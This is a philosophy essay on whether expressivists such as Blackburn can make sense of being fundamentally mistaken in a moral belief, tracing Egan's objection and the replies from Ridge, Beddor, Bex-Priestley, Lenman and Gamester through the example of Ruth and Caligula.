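Blackburn gave the best-known answer in *Ruling Passions* (1998). He admires information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence. He knows that other people lack some of these and hold bad opinions as a result, and he thinks it would be "unpardonably smug" to suppose he is any different. On his account, a man who suspects he is wrong to approve of eating meat suspects that improving in one of these respects would change his mind. Perhaps he would disapprove if he knew more about farms or imagined the animals' lives more vividly. He examines one opinion while relying on others, as sailors repair a ship at sea by standing on some planks while they replace others.

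Blackburn is explaining only what state of mind the man is in when he doubts himself, not defining moral error. Blackburn can still say, without saying more, that the man is mistaken if eating meat is wrong.

A person's idea of an improvement can itself improve. Bex-Priestley imagines admiring Irene, a better-informed and more sensitive observer. Irene may admire somebody else, whose standards we should then prefer to hers, and so on until we perhaps reach Edna, who sees no way to become better. If I think it was wrong to invade Iraq in 2003 but suspect I am mistaken, I suspect that Edna might disagree with me.

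### Egan's objection

Egan (2007), in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, accepts that this account explains many of our doubts, but argues that it fails for the deepest ones. He calls a moral belief stable if no change that the believer would endorse as an improvement would lead her to abandon it. Since people's standards change, Ridge asks when the believer has to endorse each change, and settles on the moment at which it happens. There is then no rational way for her to give the belief up. A person is *fundamentally* mistaken, in Egan's sense, if she has a moral belief that is stable and mistaken. His argument runs:

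1. I have no guarantee against a kind of moral error that other people can make.
2. Other people can be fundamentally mistaken.
3. On Blackburn's account, my belief is mistaken only if some improvement would lead me to abandon it. If it is stable, no improvement would.
4. So I can't be fundamentally mistaken.
5. So I have a guarantee against a kind of moral error that other people can make, which contradicts the first step.

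By a guarantee, Egan means something I could know from the theory alone, without comparing my opinions with anybody else's.

Suppose two people have stable but opposite attitudes to cruelty. Caligula, in Gibbard's fictional version of the emperor, knows all the facts, has perfectly coherent attitudes and aims only to make others suffer as much as possible. Ruth opposes cruelty.

Ruth first asks whether Caligula might be mistaken. She admires sympathy, and she thinks he would give up cruelty if he were more sympathetic. His attitude is stable because he wouldn't regard becoming more sympathetic as an improvement, but she does, so she can think him mistaken. When she asks the same question about herself, the improvements that count are the ones she would endorse, and we have supposed that none of those would change her mind. On Blackburn's account, then, she has no possible mistake to worry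 about. If Caligula is also an expressivist, and admires hardness as she admires sympathy, he can use the same reasoning to conclude that Ruth is mistaken and that he has nothing to worry about.

| Who is judging | Could Caligula's stable attitude be mistaken? | Could Ruth's stable attitude be mistaken? |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Yes | No |
| Caligula | No | Yes |

Ridge doubts that this is even coherent, since Ruth must admit that Caligula can correctly infer from expressivism that he has the same special guarantee.

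The guarantee implies only that if Ruth is wrong about cruelty, she could in principle find out by steps that she would endorse. She can't assume the same about Caligula. She also can't conclude from the guarantee that she is right, because she may not know that her attitude is stable.

### Improvements that a person wouldn't recognise

Blackburn replied in 2009 that Egan had conflated two ideas. A belief is stable if it would survive every change that the believer would *regard* as an improvement. Blackburn agrees that a belief is true if it would survive every change that *is* an improvement, but he denies that stability is enough for truth. Caligula can't see that sympathy would improve him, and Ruth may also fail to see that some change would improve her. Her attitude could then be both stable and mistaken.

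Ridge and Bex-Priestley agree that Egan's wording slips between these two ideas. But Sebastian Köhler argued in 2015 that the objection doesn't depend on this slip. He asked what state of mind Ruth would be in if she thought she might be fundamentally mistaken. Her thought about Caligula is easy to describe. She believes that his attitude would survive every change he regards as an improvement, she approves of certain changes, and she believes that those changes might remove his attitude. If she tries to think this about herself, the changes she approves of are the same as the changes she regards as improvements, so she would have to believe both that they wouldn't remove her attitude and that they might.

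Blackburn could object that this assumes Ruth can't distinguish real improvements from what she regards as improvements. Ridge answers that quasi-realists have undertaken to earn the right to say what realists say, so they can't object when asked to earn it. This seems fair. Ruth can say the words "There may be improvements that I wouldn't recognise", but an expressivist has to explain which attitude those words express, and Blackburn's distinction doesn't explain that.

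Blackburn also says that any false belief can be improved in at least one way, by replacing it with the truth. Beddor, in *Fallibility for Expressivists* (2020), objects that this makes the account circular, because it explains the fear of error as a fear that one's belief wouldn't survive improvement, and explains improvement partly as the removal of error.

### What would change Ruth's mind and what could

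Ridge thinks that the objection, even as Köhler restates it, confuses "would" with "could". He is extremely confident that if he dropped his pen it would fall. He also allows that he might drop it and it might not fall, because he hasn't completely ruled out a fairy holding it up. These thoughts are consistent, since the first is about what would happen in circumstances much like the actual ones and the second covers every remote possibility that he can't exclude.

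Similarly, Ruth can believe that nothing she would learn or reflect on would end her opposition to cruelty, while allowing that some very unlikely discovery could. Ridge's own example is his belief that pleasure is sometimes good for its own sake. He doubts that a moral saint whose opinion he trusted would tell him otherwise, but he isn't certain.

The contradiction returns if Ruth is certain that no improvement could change her mind. Ridge calls such a belief "hyper-stable". He replies that anybody who thinks this about one of her moral beliefs is already being smug, whether or not she is an expressivist. Clever people have argued for the error theory, on which nothing is good, and he thinks it would be arrogant to give them no chance of being right. We can all be certain that pleasure is either good or not good, but this certainty gives nobody an advantage over anyone else.

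Bex-Priestley answers that Ridge has two faults in mind, being too certain and claiming a guarantee that others lack. Ruth can avoid being too certain and still have the guarantee. She needn't believe that her attitude is stable to ask what would follow if it were. On Blackburn's account she must accept that, necessarily, if her judgement is stable then it is true, which no realist would accept about her own judgements.

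Gamester clarifies the problem by returning to the pen. One can consistently think that the pen would fall and that it could fail to fall, but not that it could both fall and fail to fall. Similarly, Ridge has shown that Ruth can believe her attitude is stable and still think that it could be mistaken, but not that she can think it could be *both* stable and mistaken, which is what she thinks about Caligula's. Ridge does say that if Ruth imagines becoming more dogmatic, she can judge this imagined self by her present standards. But that doesn't help if her attitude is already stable and she doesn't know it, so his account narrows her immunity without removing it.

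### Starting from the word "might"

Beddor thinks Blackburn should have first explained "might" in general and then applied the explanation to morality. Someone who says "It might be raining" expresses some confidence that it is raining, but needn't be describing anyone's evidence. A dog can think that its owner might give it a bone without having any opinion about what information it has.

On this account, when a student called Ava says that she believes eating meat is wrong but might be mistaken, she is reporting a belief and expressing less than complete confidence in it. She can also say that she might be mistaken even if her belief would survive every improvement. She is then expressing some confidence that eating meat isn't wrong, on the supposition that her belief would survive. Ruth can have the same kind of doubt about cruelty without contradicting herself, because she isn't making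 two predictions about whether she would change her mind.

Beddor, following Schroeder, also thinks Blackburn's account has a strange consequence for "might". It treats "It might not be wrong to eat meat" as equivalent to "I might not disapprove of eating meat if I were an ideal judge." Yet expressivists deny that the two sentences are equivalent when "might" is removed, since they don't take "It is not wrong to eat meat" to report what anyone would feel.

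Expressivists then have to explain degrees of moral confidence, which they can't do with degrees of disapproval alone. Michael Smith pointed out in 2002 that a person can be fairly confident that an act is very wrong, or very confident that it is slightly wrong. Moral judgments therefore vary in both confidence and severity, but disapproval varies only in strength. Beddor adapts a solution from Gibbard and Andrew Sepielli, on which judging an act wrong is planning to blame people for it. How severely Ava plans to blame meat-eaters corresponds to how wrong she thinks eating meat is, and how committed she is to the plan corresponds to how confident she is. If her commitment consists in dispositions, an 80% commitment might mean that she would show them in 80% of the relevant situations.

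Her doubt about a stable belief is then a kind of indecision. Even supposing that her belief would survive every improvement, she isn't fully committed to blaming anyone. Beddor compares her to somebody choosing between becoming a surgeon and a philosopher, who would still be torn if she knew everything about both careers.

This seems to me the most promising reply to Egan, because it lets Ruth have the same doubt about herself that she has about Caligula. But someone torn between two careers needn't think either choice would be a mistake, so it isn't obvious that indecision amounts to fear of error. Beddor also considers a speaker who has fully made up her mind to blame meat-eaters but says she is unsure whether they do anything wrong. On his theory, her remark should be incoherent. He doubts that it is clearly coherent, and adds that every expressivist faces a similar problem with disapproval.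 If Ruth has no hesitation about cruelty, she can't say that she might be mistaken, and neither can a realist who is rationally certain.

### Smugness as a fault in conversation

Before Ridge and Beddor, Lenman (2014) had taken a different approach in *Gibbardian Humility*, asking why smugness is a vice. He thinks it is mainly a vice in people who are discussing a moral disagreement and have to go on living together. The opposite vice is having so little confidence that anyone can push you around. A good participant avoids both, and doesn't demand that others be more open to persuasion than she is. This rule treats both sides alike, and an expressivist can follow it as well as anybody.

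Lenman thinks that people who can talk to each other seldom disagree fundamentally. For a clear case of fundamental disagreement, he imagines the Others, clever beings in a remote galaxy whose morality strikes us as alien and rather horrible. He says they are just very different from us, and he doesn't want to insist that he is right and they are wrong. The purpose of moral discussion, he says, is to reach an understanding with people we might live with.

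Gamester asks what Lenman would say if the Others arrived on Earth. Caligula raises the same difficulty without having to arrive from elsewhere, since he could live next door. Ruth would have to deal with him, and she would want to say that he was wrong about cruelty, not merely different. Lenman's rule covers how she should behave in an argument with him, but it doesn't let her think that her own stable attitude might be the mistaken one. Lenman doesn't regard this as a loss. He thinks moral truth isn't objective enough for anyone to be cut off from it in the way Egan describes, and that we should worry more about being cut off from each other.

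### How much the immunity matters

Bex-Priestley argues that expressivists can't coherently believe that they are fundamentally mistaken. He concludes that quasi-realism, as Blackburn first described it, fails because realists can make a claim about their own moral judgements that expressivists can't. But his argument relies on Blackburn's account of doubt, so an expressivist who prefers Beddor's can resist it.

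Bex-Priestley sees three ways for the expressivist to respond. She could hold that everyone who went on improving would eventually agree, so that nobody is beyond correction. She could become a relativist and say that Caligula's stable judgements are true for him. Or she could accept that she is immune to a kind of error that others can make. Bex-Priestley chooses the last, because he can't accept that Caligula speaks the truth about torture.

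Bex-Priestley accepts that he can't believe any false moral judgement of his is beyond correction, but he thinks this does expressivism very little harm. He can still doubt every one of his moral judgements, and he believes that many people are better at moral thinking than he is. He has also never met anybody whose false judgements he thinks are beyond correction. He knows from the theory alone that his own can be corrected, but he has to find this out about other people, including his past and future selves, by looking at what they are like. Egan holds that giving up the equality between oneself and others would force a major revision of ordinary moral thought. Bex-Priestley replies that ordinary people have no opinion about what they could know from a theory alone, and that he will go on doubting himself exactly as before.

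Gamester thinks this is half right. Ruth can point to Caligula's lack of sympathy, which is a better reason for trusting her judgement over his than the fact that it is hers. But suppose she disagrees fundamentally about eating meat with someone whose outlook she considers as good as her own, perhaps because he is better informed while her views are more coherent. If she claimed immunity here, her only basis would be that she is Ruth.

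He proposes that a moral question has no definite answer when reasonable outlooks disagree about it fundamentally. We already accept that some moral questions are like this. It is fine to tap somebody on the shoulder to get their attention and wrong to punch them, but there may be no exact amount of force at which the contact becomes wrong. (Gamester, in *Expressivism and Moral Vagueness*, argues separately that expressivists can make sense of such borderline cases.) Neither Ruth nor her equal is then definitely mistaken, so neither has an advantage over the other. Caligula is still definitely mistaken on this proposal, provided that Ruth would still think his outlook unreasonable after improving her own as far as she could.

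If many disputes between reasonable people were fundamental, many important questions would have no definite answers. Gamester suspects that not many of these disputes are. He thinks, for example, that reasonable people who approve of eating meat could in principle change their minds. That is a guess about where careful thinking would lead, and it is hard to see how anyone could confirm it.

### Whether realists can doubt themselves more deeply

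A realist can easily state the thought that Egan wants. She thinks that the moral facts are separate from her beliefs about them, so her beliefs might still be wrong however much they improved. If Ruth is a realist, she can say this about her own opposition to cruelty as easily as about Caligula's support for it.

She then has to explain why she doesn't think it likely. She will say that Caligula's moral sense is defective, but Bex-Priestley asks how she knows that hers isn't the defective one. She can test her opposition to cruelty only against her other moral beliefs, which may also be wrong if her moral sense is defective, and Caligula's judgements pass the same sort of test.

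Sharon Street's argument from evolution makes the difficulty worse. As Lenman presents it, natural selection has strongly influenced which moral judgements we are inclined to make. If it did so without tracking independent moral facts, our judgements could match those facts only by a remarkable coincidence. Street thinks the claim that evolution did track them is scientifically indefensible. She aims the argument at quasi-realists too, since they also say moral truth is independent of our attitudes. Gibbard replied that quasi-realists need to imitate only a "tempered" realism, which has standards for when to trust a moral judgement but doesn't treat our judgements as instruments for detecting separate facts.

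Some cognitivists, by contrast, can treat Ruth and Caligula alike by ruling out fundamental error for everyone. If Smith was right in 1994 that all fully rational people would agree about what to want, then nobody's mistakes would survive complete improvement, including Caligula's. But Smith later conceded that he hadn't established that they would agree.

Bex-Priestley thinks that expressivists have the advantage here. An expressivist who accepts Blackburn's account can't coherently regard herself as hopelessly cut off from moral truth, so she doesn't have to answer a sceptic who suggests that she is. The advantage is modest, because Caligula can dismiss the sceptic in the same way. And if the worry makes sense, it could still be true of her even though she can't coherently have it.

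An expressivist can make some room for the worry by acknowledging that expressivism might be false. Gamester observes that if there are independent moral facts, even her stable attitudes may fail to match them. So Ruth can fear that she is fundamentally mistaken about cruelty to the extent that she doubts her theory of what moral judgements are. A realist can have the same fear without doubting her theory, though she has no better way than Ruth of finding out whether the fear is justified.
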